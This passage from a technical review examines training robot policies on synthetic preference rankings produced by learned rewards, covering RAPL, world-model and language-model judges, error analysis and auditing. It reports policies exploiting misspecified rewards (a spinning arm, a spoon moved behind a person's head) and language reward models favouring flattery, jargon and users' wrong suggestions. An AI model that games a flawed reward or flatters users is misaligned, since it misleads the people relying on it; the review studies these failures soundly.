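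$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta\left[(e_\theta^w - e_\theta^l) - (e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\right]\right)\right]$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, $\theta$ the policy in training and ref the frozen copy. Suppose all four errors start at 0.30. If training lowers the winner's error to 0.25 and raises the loser's to 0.35, the bracket becomes −0.10. With $\beta$ = 10, the predicted probability that the winner is better rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

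### More pairs than scores

Seven rollouts from each of ten scenes give 10 × 21 = 210 pairs from only 70 robot runs. With 14 rollouts per scene, 140 runs would give 910 pairs. The method scales well because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rollouts per scene, and each new score takes only some computing.

Ranking seven videos for each of ten scenes produces 210 pairs whether a person or the learned reward does it. The learned reward saves the time a person would spend watching and comparing the videos, but the robot still has to make all 70 runs.

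The 210 pairs also contain much less information than 210 independent judgments. In a scene with seven rollouts, the six comparisons between adjacent rollouts in the ranking determine the other fifteen. Twenty-one independent labels have about 2.1 million possible combinations, while seven rollouts have only 5,040 possible orders.

One wrong score can mislabel several pairs. Each of a scene's seven rollouts appears in six pairs, so if glare on the camera moves the best grasp to last place, all six of its pairs have the wrong winner, and label accuracy for that scene falls to 15 out of 21, or 71%. A rollout that drops only from first place to third mislabels two pairs. If the best grasp were ranked last in seven of every ten scenes, 10% of the scores would be wrong but 20% of the labels.

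Even the 70 scores are not independent, because they all come from one reward fitted to the same 20 human rankings. Suppose the edge grasps in those rankings were all filmed in daylight. The encoder might learn to respond to brightness, and every later video filmed under a lamp would score lower. More rollouts would then repeat the mistake. Synthetic rankings apply what is already in the 20 rankings, the preferred video and the pre-trained encoder to behavior that the policy actually produces, but they can't add new information about what the user wants.

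Many of the pairs may also provide little information about the user's preference. If one in five sampled cup grasps were good, only 32% of the pairs, or about 67 of 210, would compare a good grasp with a bad one. Nearly all the others would compare two bad grasps. The order of two bad grasps might still be meaningful if one came closer to the handle, but it might also depend on the light or the speed of the arm. In about a fifth of the scenes, none of the seven grasps would be good, and the procedure would train the policy toward the least bad one.

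Ordering also discards the size of the differences between scores. A pair of rollouts scored −0.10 and −0.43 makes one training example, and so does a pair scored −0.42 and −0.43, even though the second pair's scores are nearly equal.

### Three tasks on a real robot

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a Franka arm with three tasks. In one, the user wants the robot to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, because that could contaminate the water. The other two use the bag of chips and the fork, with the preferences described earlier.

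For each task, they trained a starting policy on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing it. The policy took the current and previous images from a camera on the robot's wrist and another watching the scene. They ran it from randomly arranged scenes and asked the user for 20 rankings of the resulting videos. They then fitted the reward and used it to produce 200 synthetic rankings for DPO. They do not report how many rollouts they recorded from each scene, so we can't tell how many separate scores the 200 rankings contain.

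The test used 15 random scenes per task. In each scene, the program sampled 100 movement plans from the policy, merged similar plans into four groups and carried out the most likely one. The user then graded the result as good or bad. The table gives the share of good results.

| Task | Starting policy | 100 human rankings | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Direct reward prediction, 20 | Direct reward prediction, 60 |
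|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bag of chips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The policy in the third column trained directly on human rankings. For the last two columns, direct prediction learned from 20 or 60 human rankings and then generated the synthetic ones. RAPL and the policy trained on human rankings both average 0.67 across the tasks. Direct prediction averages 0.50 with 60 human rankings and 0.27 with 20, the same as the starting policy.

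The most informative comparison is between the two methods with 20 rankings, since they used the same answers from the user and the same training procedure. RAPL's labels improved the policy on every task. Labels from direct prediction changed little, though the score on the fork fell from 0.2 to 0.1. Labels computed with R3M, one of the encoders trained without rankings, lowered the score from 0.4 to 0.1 on the bag and from 0.2 to zero on the fork. Even a large set of synthetic rankings can therefore fail to improve a policy, or make it worse.

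### How much the hardware results establish

With only 15 runs, a score of 0.8 means 12 successes, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 93% for the underlying success rate. The starting policy's 3 successes on the cup give an interval of about 7% to 45%, so the improvement there is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the fork and the bag, the intervals before and after training overlap.

Across all three tasks, RAPL succeeded in about 30 of 45 runs and the starting policy in 12, which is a clear gain. But direct prediction from 60 rankings succeeded in 22 or 23, and its gap from RAPL could easily be due to chance. Some counts are uncertain by one because the published scores are rounded. These intervals also account only for chance variation in the test scenes. Tian and colleagues give a single score for each reward and task, so their results don't show how much the scores would change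 with a different set of 200 synthetic rankings or another training run.

RAPL's policy beat the human-labeled policy by one or two runs each on the cup and the bag. If the lead is real, the more likely cause is that RAPL's policy trained on 200 rankings and the human-labeled policy trained on 100. Better labels can't explain it, because the human labels come from the person whose preferences define success. Training both policies on the same number of rankings would have been a fairer test of the synthetic labels.

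The paper's claim of "5x less" human data compares RAPL's 20 rankings with those 100. By the paper's notation, each of the 20 is an ordering of three videos, which contains three pairwise comparisons. If each of the 100 is a single pair, as DPO requires, the user made 60 comparisons for RAPL instead of 100, a much smaller saving than 5x. The count also leaves out any effort spent choosing the preferred video. Tian and colleagues did not test DPO trained directly on the 20 human rankings, without a learned reward, which would show how much the synthetic rankings add.

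The test can also exaggerate a change in behavior, because the robot always carries out the most likely group of plans. For example, if 45 of the 100 plans for a scene hold the bag by the edges and 55 squeeze the middle, the robot squeezes and the user grades the run as bad. If training moves ten plans from squeezing to holding the edges, the grade changes to good, although the policy would still squeeze the bag 45% of the time if it picked its plans at random. Choosing the most likely group is a reasonable way to run a robot, and it applied equally to every policy in the table, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the policy's plans are good.

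The largest gap is that Tian and colleagues never report how accurate RAPL's synthetic rankings are, though they hypothesize that the rankings are accurate. They could have measured this with little effort by asking the user to rank a sample of the 200 pairs without seeing the synthetic answers. The improved policies are indirect evidence that the rankings were often right, but they don't establish whether accuracy was 70% or 95%, or which kinds of grasp the reward misranked.

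Such a check would be most interesting on the fork task. It was RAPL's weakest task and the only one on which human labels gave better results, by two to four runs. It is also the only one of the three where the user states separate wishes about the grip and the placement. Fitting distances to overall rankings tends to merge such wishes into one measure of badness, so one would expect a lower score on this task. With so few runs, the lower score may also be due to chance.

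### Judges that never ask the user

Tian and colleagues argued in 2024 that the synthetic feedback then common for language models didn't transfer to robots, because no good open model could judge the behavior of many different robots. Since then, several groups have built judges for robots by other means. None of them needs rankings from a user, but they differ in whose wishes, if anyone's, their labels reflect.

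Hung and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their judge uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after a given sequence of movements. It compares the predicted view with an image of the goal, in the world model's own features, and adds half the distance between the proposed movements and those of a human expert in the training data:

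$$R(a) = -\lVert J(o_g) - W(o, a) \rVert_1 - 0.5\,\lVert a^* - a \rVert_1$$

Here $o$ is the current image, $a$ the proposed sequence of five movements, $W(o,a)$ the predicted features of the resulting view, $J(o_g)$ the features of the goal image and $a^*$ the expert's movements. The program samples several sequences for the same image, scores them and forms pairs for DPO. Because the world model predicts the outcome, the robot doesn't have to move, as it still does with RAPL. But the labels now depend on the predictions being right, and Hung and colleagues describe the world model as noisy because they adapted it with limited data.

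They compared several versions of the reward in SimplerEnv, a simulator built to match real robot scenes, and on a real Galaxea A1 arm with 13 tasks and ten trials of each.

| Reward used for ranking | SimplerEnv, visual matching | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.9% | 56.9% |
| Final goal image | 76.4% | not tested |
| Next subgoal image | 78.7% | not tested |
| Expert's movements | 81.2% | 57.7% |
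| Final goal and expert's movements | 82.8% | 61.5% |
| Next subgoal and expert's movements | 79.0% | 70.0% |

The reward that worked best in simulation was not the best on the real arm. The 13-point gain on the real arm came from the best of three rewards, which raised successes from 74 to 91 in 130 trials. That result is encouraging but not overwhelming. The real arm also used a different version of the policy, which outputs movements as a series of symbols. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, the starting policy already succeeded 94.5% of the time, and DPO raised this only to 95.0%.

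Ranking by the final goal alone made the policy worse in SimplerEnv. Most of the loss came from a task of moving one object near another, where success fell from 78.7% to 73.9%. Hung and colleagues point out that the robot has to avoid obstacles in this task, and a reward for reaching the goal doesn't account for them. Adding the expert's movements raised success to 88.0%, presumably because the expert had steered around the obstacles.

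Those movements reflect the demonstrator's way of doing the task, which may not be the user's. So does the subgoal image, which is the view recorded five steps later in the same demonstration. For the bag of chips, with demonstrations from many operators, this judge would favor the edge grasp in scenes where the operator happened to use it and the middle squeeze in the others. As with the judge of Luu and colleagues, a user could make the labels reflect her own preferences by choosing the demonstrations, but recording them herself is much more work than ranking 20 sets of videos.

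Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothVLA*, reward a quality that almost everyone wants from a robot. They had noticed that reinforcement learning with a reward only for success made a simulated arm jittery. They measured this by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which rose on average from 0.374 to 0.402 meters per second cubed. Their reward for a rollout is

$$R = I_{\mathrm{success}}\left(1 - 0.2 \times \text{average jerk}\right)$$

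where $I_{\mathrm{success}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A successful rollout with an average jerk of 0.35 gets 0.93, one with 0.40 gets 0.92, and every failure gets 0. At these levels of jerk, any success beats any failure, and smoothness decides only between successes.

Their main version uses the scores without turning them into pairs. For a group of rollouts of the same instruction, it subtracts the group's average from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This can magnify small differences just as ranking does. In a group of two, scores of 0.93 and 0.92 become +1 and −1, as 0.93 and 0 would. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the training signal therefore comes entirely from differences in smoothness.

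The resulting motion was 13.8% smoother than with standard reinforcement learning. The policy also succeeded more often when the lighting, background, layout or wording of instructions changed, averaging 46.2%, compared with 39.2% when the reward counted only success. A version trained with DPO reached 44.8%, compared with 39.2% for DPO without the smoothness term. As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the jerk penalty with random noise. On one set of tasks, average success was 48.2% with the success reward alone, 46.5% with added noise and 54.1% with the jerk penalty, so the gain did not come merely from breaking ties between successful rollouts.

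All of these tests were run in simulation, where the program can check directly whether the task succeeded. A real robot would need another way to determine success for every rollout. The designers chose the preference for smoothness, and it is the same for all users. A robot that crushed a bag of chips while lifting it smoothly would still get nearly the full score.

### Language and vision models as judges

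In principle, users could describe what they want in words to a judge that can read. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two general-purpose models to compare pairs of rollouts. A language model reads the robot's positions and actions as sequences of numbers, which show how the motion changes over time but make it easy to misjudge where things are in space. A vision-language model examines selected frames, such as those where the arm pauses or abruptly changes direction. The frames show the scene, but the model can miss details of timing.

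Each model receives a short description of the task. It assesses how well each rollout achieves the goal, picks the better one or outputs "undecided", and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. The program repeats the question several times, shuffling the order of the two rollouts, and takes a majority vote. It then combines the two models' answers with a set of weighted rules. If they disagree, the rules give more weight to a confident vision model when the two rollouts look very different, and to a confident language model when one motion is much more abrupt than the other. If neither model is confident, the program labels the pair "undecided".

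PRIMT fits a reward to these labels rather than feeding them to DPO. It then trains the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, alternating between the two steps. Wang and colleagues tested it on two simulated walking or running tasks, six simulated manipulation tasks, and a real Kinova Jaco arm. They report better results than earlier methods that used only one kind of model as the judge.

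In any procedure of this kind, the rollouts early in training are all bad in similar ways, so even a perfect judge would have little to compare. PRIMT therefore has a language model write some plausible rollouts before training begins. These don't have to be good, but they do have to differ from the policy's own attempts so that the judge has something to compare. Later, when one rollout is clearly better, a language model makes the smallest edit that would reverse the preference. The reward is then trained to give different scores at the edited steps and similar scores elsewhere. This helps identify the steps that mattered, which can't be determined from a single label for a whole rollout.

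With the prompts Wang and colleagues used, the labels reflect effectiveness at the task rather than a particular person's preferences. Someone could add a preference to the task description, such as "hold the bag by its edges", if it fits into a sentence and the models can check it from a few frames or a list of numbers. This might well take less effort than providing 20 rankings. But the preferences that call for preference learning are the hardest to put in a prompt.

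### Progress and the manner of doing a task

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that three recent general-purpose robot rewards, Robometer, RoboReward and TopReward, focus on how far a task has advanced and neglect how the robot does it. A robot setting a table, for example, should also avoid breaking plates or pointing a knife at someone.

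Torne and colleagues also criticize asking people which of two rollouts is better overall. In one of their tasks, a robot moves toast to a plate with a spatula. One rollout might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to choose between these, so their answers become noisy. Torne and colleagues instead let people name their own criteria, such as speed or care, and say which rollout is better on each. A single network trained on all the answers takes a video and the name of a criterion and outputs a score for that criterion. In the fork example, a user could judge grip and placement separately instead of weighing one against the other.

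The learned reward then scores every rollout, including those nobody compared. Here too, a model extends a person's judgments to new behavior, but it produces several scores per rollout instead of a ranking. The policy learns to imitate all the rollouts, good and bad, with their scores as an extra input. At test time, the operator asks for high scores, and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high scores in training.

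On four real tasks, with 20 test runs per method, this approach beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. Policies that learned only from success or failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. These results support the objection only indirectly, because Torne and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the three progress rewards they criticize. The closest comparison was a policy guided by estimates of success and of the time remaining.

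The benefit of separate criteria was also less consistent in simulation. On a task of placing two objects in the correct containers in the correct order, the policy trained on separate criteria succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% with single overall preferences and a similar number of comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. Averaging the criteria into one score and using a different training method gave only 18%, but most of that drop probably comes from the training method, since single preferences did so well. The clearest advantage of separate criteria appeared when the policy had to combine a speed and a location that never appeared together in the demonstrations. These included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. The policy trained on separate criteria learned to place the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration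 had, while the policy trained on single preferences did not.

RAPL's hardware experiment gives more direct evidence about progress, because Tian and colleagues also produced rankings with temporal cycle-consistency, the progress measure from their simulations. The resulting policy scored 0.4 on the cup, compared with RAPL's 0.8, and 0.1 on the fork, compared with RAPL's 0.5. On the bag it scored 0.6, the same as the policy trained on human rankings and one or two runs behind RAPL. A progress measure can therefore happen to match the user's preferences on one task and miss them on another, and finding out which requires some rankings or grades from her.

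The freeform method requires more human feedback than RAPL, whose user provided 20 rankings. For the toast task alone, Torne and colleagues collected comparisons of 295 pairs of rollouts, with about five judgments per pair and 41 criteria in total. Each judgment took about half as long as an overall preference, because people could make several judgments after watching the videos once. Even so, five judgments on a pair would take about two and a half times as long as a single overall preference.

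Torne and colleagues collected new judgments after each round of training, which let the criteria change as the policy improved. When the robot was learning to fold a pair of shorts, people first judged whether it made each fold at all. Once it folded reliably, they began to judge the wrinkles and the alignment of the edges. A reward fitted only to rankings of the early attempts would have been trained without any examples of a neat fold.

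## When a synthetic ranking is likely to be right

A synthetic ranking is likely to match the person's own when five conditions hold:

1. The features include what she cares about.
2. The features leave out what merely went along with it in the ranked examples, such as the color of the table under the good grasps.
3. The two rollouts resemble the ones she ranked.
4. The gap between their scores is large compared with the reward's usual error.
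5. She still wants what she wanted when she gave the rankings.

Of these, only the score gap is something a program can read off for every pair.

### How accuracy depends on the score gap

Suppose the learned reward gives each rollout its true reward plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, so about two scores in three land within $s$ of the truth. The judge puts a pair in the wrong order only if the difference between the two errors outweighs the true gap $\Delta$. That difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, because the variances of independent errors add up. The probability of a correct order is therefore

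$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| True gap | Correct order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5$s$ | 64% |
| $s$ | 76% |
| 2$s$ | 92% |
| 3$s$ | 98% |

If $s$ were 0.1, the judge would correctly order two grasps with true rewards of −0.10 and −0.43 about 99% of the time. For a pair at −0.42 and −0.43, it would do so about 53% of the time.

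The program can't measure the true gap, though, only the gap between two learned scores, which is partly real and partly error. Error usually inflates a large learned gap. If the rollouts' true rewards vary as much as the errors do, a learned gap of $s$ gives the right order only 69% of the time, and a learned gap of 2$s$ only 84%. Accuracy over all pairs is then 75%, and it falls to about 65% if the true rewards vary half as much. A judge therefore becomes less accurate as the policy's rollouts grow more alike, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

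Errors that two rollouts share do not change their ranking. If a dim room lowers both scores by 0.2, the order stays the same, which is another reason to compare rollouts from the same scene.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose 20% of 200 synthetic rankings are wrong and the mistakes are random. Each correct ranking adds evidence for the right answer and each wrong one cancels a correct one, so the average ranking provides 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the signal of a clean one. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the signal by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. In close comparisons, the scatter between rankings stays about the same. For a given scatter, the number of rankings needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of the signal, so the 200 rankings carry roughly as much information as 200 × 0.6² = 72 clean ones.

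The figure would be 128 at an error rate of 10%, 32 at 30%, and 8 at 40%. These are upper limits, because random flips lower the figure further when a comparison is easy and clean labels vary little.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives a guarantee in which the number of labels required also grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) also describes noise by a single flip rate. Its theory assumes the rate is known, but in practice users have to tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

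A flip rate describes systematic mistakes poorly. If the reward has learned to respond to brightness instead of the grip, producing 20,000 labels rather than 200 only repeats the mistake more often, and the policy learns it more thoroughly.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Suppose a fifth of the scenes are lit by a lamp whose glare makes edge grasps score badly, and the judge gets exactly those scenes backward. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as if a random fifth of its labels were flipped. Random flips would only somewhat weaken the policy's preference for holding the bag by the edges, but these labels would teach it to squeeze the bag whenever the lamp is on.

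Even the less regular errors of a learned reward are not quite random, because it gives the same video the same score every time. Scoring a video again therefore does not reduce the error.

### Accurate rewards that trained bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that pass the usual test but fail in use. Their main experiments use three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

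For each task, they recorded 324 rollouts of an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They ranked all 52,326 possible pairs by the true reward and fitted a neural network to the rankings. Then they trained one policy on this learned reward and another on the true reward.

On 1,770 new pairs from 60 other rollouts, the learned reward agreed with the true reward 96.6% of the time in Reacher, 97.6% in Feeding and 92.8% in Itch Scratching.

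| Task | Reward used in training | Score by learned reward | Score by true reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | Learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | True | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward. The failure therefore came from the reward, since reinforcement learning successfully maximized it.

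In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. True rewards in the recorded rollouts happened to be slightly higher at higher joint speeds, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. Suppose, for illustration, that this weight is 0.1 and that distance to the target changes the score by 10. At speeds of up to 5, the speed term adds at most 0.5, too little to change many rankings. At a speed of 500, it adds 50. The test pairs couldn't reveal the problem because no recorded arm spun that fast.

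In almost all of the Feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are the same until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past it, so the reward was highest behind the person's head.

The test pairs came from the same kind of rollouts as the training pairs, so high accuracy showed only that the network could correctly rank behaviors like those already recorded. Many of the pairs were presumably also easy, comparing a near-expert rollout with a near-random one. Policy training, however, searches for the highest score over everything the robot can do, including behavior nobody has recorded.

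Adding more rankings of the same kind improved some results and worsened others. In Reacher, increasing the number of rankings from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward of the resulting policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, success rose from 6% to 60%. On a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right once it was trained on 7,140 rankings.

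RAPL's hardware experiments probably ran less of this risk. A single stage of DPO compares rollouts that the starting policy has already produced, so training doesn't involve a search for high scores. These rollouts are also the kind the user ranked. RAPL's reward can't exceed zero, so a stray feature such as speed can't raise it without limit. Repeated training against the same reward would reintroduce the search for high scores.

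### Missing features and misleading ones

Tien and colleagues also varied which inputs the reward network received. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and motor effort. Removing the other inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, improved the policy drastically, and the more of them were left in, the worse it got. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the problem was with the spoon's position relative to the mouth. That feature matters to the person, but the network had learned to use it incorrectly.

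Leaving out a relevant feature was just as damaging. When the reward network had no observations of the food, it rewarded bringing the spoon close to the mouth even if the robot spilled the food on the way. Success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is higher than the 60% in the table, probably because this experiment used a larger reward network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without food observations. It could learn to hold the spoon level as long as the reward accounted for spills. A judge may therefore need more information about the scene than the robot does.

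The relevant information also has to come in a form that the network can use. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the spot some distance from its previous contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the quantities involved but failed to combine them, even with more data and capacity. It did far better when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. RAPL might well fail on such a task too, because it computes features from single images, which don't show where the previous contact was.

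Mistaken rankings did more harm than a simple calculation for random label flips would suggest. One simulated person chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which mislabeled just under 3% of the pairs. By that calculation, this error rate should be equivalent to losing about 12% of the data. But the resulting policies performed much worse, even though test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Adding more of these noisy rankings also seemed to make things worse. The calculation treats the labels as evidence on a single question, but a network with many inputs can presumably use irrelevant inputs to fit the wrong labels.

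The measured distances between rewards are consistent with this account. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels when measured on the rollouts used for fitting (0.136 versus 0.165). It was further away when measured on the rollouts that appeared during policy training (0.164 versus 0.130).

Sometimes the rankings fit two goals equally well. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks around this ambiguity. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, the rollout ends with still water, so "reach the goal" and "keep the water still" can explain much the same rankings.

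In the version with lava on the map, standard preference learning achieved an average true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread is wide because the learned reward tracked the goal in some runs and the water in others.

Chen and colleagues did better with a method that places each new rollout in one complete ordering and always selects for feedback the rollout whose place would reveal the most about the reward. It averaged 17.7 on the lava task, with a standard deviation of 2.0. They concede that five runs per task give only modest statistical support. Every method did badly on a task that required walking to a particular door.

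Settling such a case takes an example where the coincidence doesn't hold, such as a rollout that stops halfway with perfectly still water. A stated reason may also settle it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people explain their choices and reports that rewards fitted to both choices and reasons rely on misleading features much less than those of competing methods. A user who provides only 20 rankings might well find it easier to add "because it held the edge" than to rank more videos.

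### Measured biases in language reward models

The same problem affects the rewards used to train language models, where the misleading features are mostly length and style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states that a sound reward's score should not change when only an irrelevant attribute of an answer changes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with people's, using answers that a language model had rewritten to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The choices of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness. On average, the exaggerated attributes had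 a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with the people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the reward models' bias toward jargon to the human rankings used to train them. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may exist because better-informed answers use more technical terms, but the reward models turned it into a strong one. Human rankings can therefore cause systematic errors in synthetic ones, even when the people who gave them don't share the bias.

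More recent reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. In another test, they added a wrong suggestion from the user, using only questions that a reward model got right without it. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

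The direction of a bias can also differ between models. An older reward model in the test favored long-winded answers. The developers of several newer ones had curated the training data to remove that preference but overcorrected, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer judge has the same bias as an earlier one, or that an attempt to remove the bias succeeded.

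These error rates come from pairs designed to expose a weakness, and ordinary pairs would show fewer errors. The testing method is also useful beyond language. For example, someone could film the same grasp on two different tablecloths and check whether the score changes, without needing a human ranking.

### Rollouts the policy produces now

The spinning arm in Reacher is an extreme example of what can happen when a learned reward scores behavior unlike anything in its training data. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever training changes a policy, so a check on last month's rollouts may be weak evidence that the reward is accurate on today's.

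Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem even in systems that keep collecting rankings during training. Such systems store the policy's past rollouts and select clips for a person to compare, either at random or where several copies of the reward disagree most. Hu and colleagues calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce the movements in the selected clips, so much of the feedback improved the reward for behavior that the policy no longer tended to produce.

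Their remedy is to select clips only from the most recent rollouts. On three simulated walking and running tasks, this change alone brought the clips closer to the policy's current behavior and considerably improved its performance. Their full method also changes how the policy reuses old data and cuts each clip into shorter ones. After 100 comparisons on one walking task, it scored 803, against 389 for the system it builds on and 949 for training on the true reward. Results were worse when a fifth or half of the clips came from all stored rollouts instead. The experiments used a formula to answer every comparison, so they don't show how well people would judge clips of such similar behavior.

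A simple bound explains why it matters where the errors lie. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward's average error per step over the situations that the current policy visits, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The reward's errors can then shift the policy's estimated value, on average over those situations, by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

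With $\gamma$ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. Errors in situations that the policy never visits don't enter the formula. But a reward that is accurate only around the current policy needs to be checked again once training has moved the policy elsewhere.

Tian and colleagues ran a single round, which largely avoids this problem because the user's rankings and the reward's labels both covered rollouts from the same policy. In a second round, the reward would have to rank rollouts from a policy that mostly holds the bag by the edges. Perhaps nearly every pair would show two edge grasps, and the original 20 rankings may contain few comparisons of that kind.

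The user's wishes can also change. Once the robot reliably holds a bag of chips by the edges, a user who only wanted her chips uncrushed may start to mind how slowly it lifts the bag. Or her child may start carrying the bag to school, making a firm grip more important than intact chips. The reward will keep producing the same labels with the same gaps, so the developer can't tell from the scores that the labels are out of date and has to ask her.

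### Auditing a sample

The 20 rankings used to fit a reward can't also be used to test it. Fitting adjusts the features until they reproduce those rankings, and a network with hundreds of adjustable weights can often reproduce them whether or not it has learned the right feature. The audit needs new human rankings, preferably of rollouts that weren't used in the fit. The developer draws a random sample of the synthetic rankings, shows the user both videos from each in random order without the judge's answer, and counts how often the user and the judge agree.

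If the synthetic rankings agree with trusted labels on 18 of 20 pairs, their estimated accuracy is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. With 45 of 50, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 79% to 96%. Even agreement on 20 of 20 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of 84%. If the mistakes are random, 200 labels carry the information of at most 32 clean ones at 70% accuracy, the low end of the first interval, and up to about 177 at 97%, the high end.

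The intervals assume that the audited pairs are independent, so no rollout should appear in more than one pair. Otherwise a single wrong score can count as several mistakes. Seven rollouts from each of ten scenes form 210 pairs, but only three pairs per scene, or 30 in total, can be chosen without reusing a rollout. Auditing 50 such pairs would require more robot runs.

An audit would also use up much of the saving in human effort. Auditing 50 pairs would raise RAPL's total from 60 comparisons to 110. Direct training on human labels needed 100 rankings, which is fewer comparisons than 110 if each ranking was a single pair. The audit is still fairly quick when the videos already exist, because the user only has to watch them. But any estimate of the effort synthetic rankings save should include the effort of checking them.

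Some disagreements between the judge and the user will come from the user's own inconsistency. If she follows the Bradley-Terry model, even a judge that ranked by her true reward would match only about 73% of her answers on pairs whose rewards differ by 1. Showing her a few pairs twice gives a rough idea of how much agreement is possible.

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that agreement on pairs is too coarse to distinguish an excellent reward from a fairly good one. They add that training a policy on each reward isn't a clean test either, because the training itself can fail. They instead generate a series of policies that should improve step by step, from imitating the rejected rollouts to behaving as in the preferred ones, and check whether the reward ranks the policies in that order. The method assumes that the preferred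 rollouts come from an optimal expert. It also needs rollouts from every policy, which are easy to collect in simulation but slow to collect on a real arm. For a household robot, counting agreements is more practical, provided the developer looks at more than the total.

The results should first be broken down by score gap. Suppose the 45 agreements are all 25 pairs with large gaps and 20 of the 25 with small gaps. Random error would produce this pattern, and it means the large-gap labels are safer to train on. If mistakes were just as common at large gaps, the reward would probably be relying on a wrong feature, and discarding the small-gap pairs would not help.

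Breaking the results down by situation can show where the judge's mistakes are concentrated. If eight of the 50 pairs were filmed under the lamp and all five disagreements are among them, the judge was right on all 42 daylight pairs but only 3 of the 8 lamp-lit ones. Eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the interval for the lamp runs from about 14% to 69%, but the result is reason enough to collect more lamp-lit pairs before training on any. The developer should choose the situations in advance, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 50 pairs will find a group that looks bad by chance. Rare situations need extra pairs, since a random sample may contain hardly any.

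The audit has to be repeated on new rollouts after the policy has trained, and it should compare them with older rollouts as well as with each other. In Reacher, a person choosing between two spinning arms might have agreed with the learned reward about half the time and learned little from the comparison. One comparison between a spinning arm and an older rollout that reached the target would have exposed the mistake.

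## Choosing and correcting synthetic rankings

Synthetic rankings can't add information about what the user wants, because the learned reward has only her own rankings and her preferred video to go on. Information theory has a general rule for such chains, the data-processing inequality:

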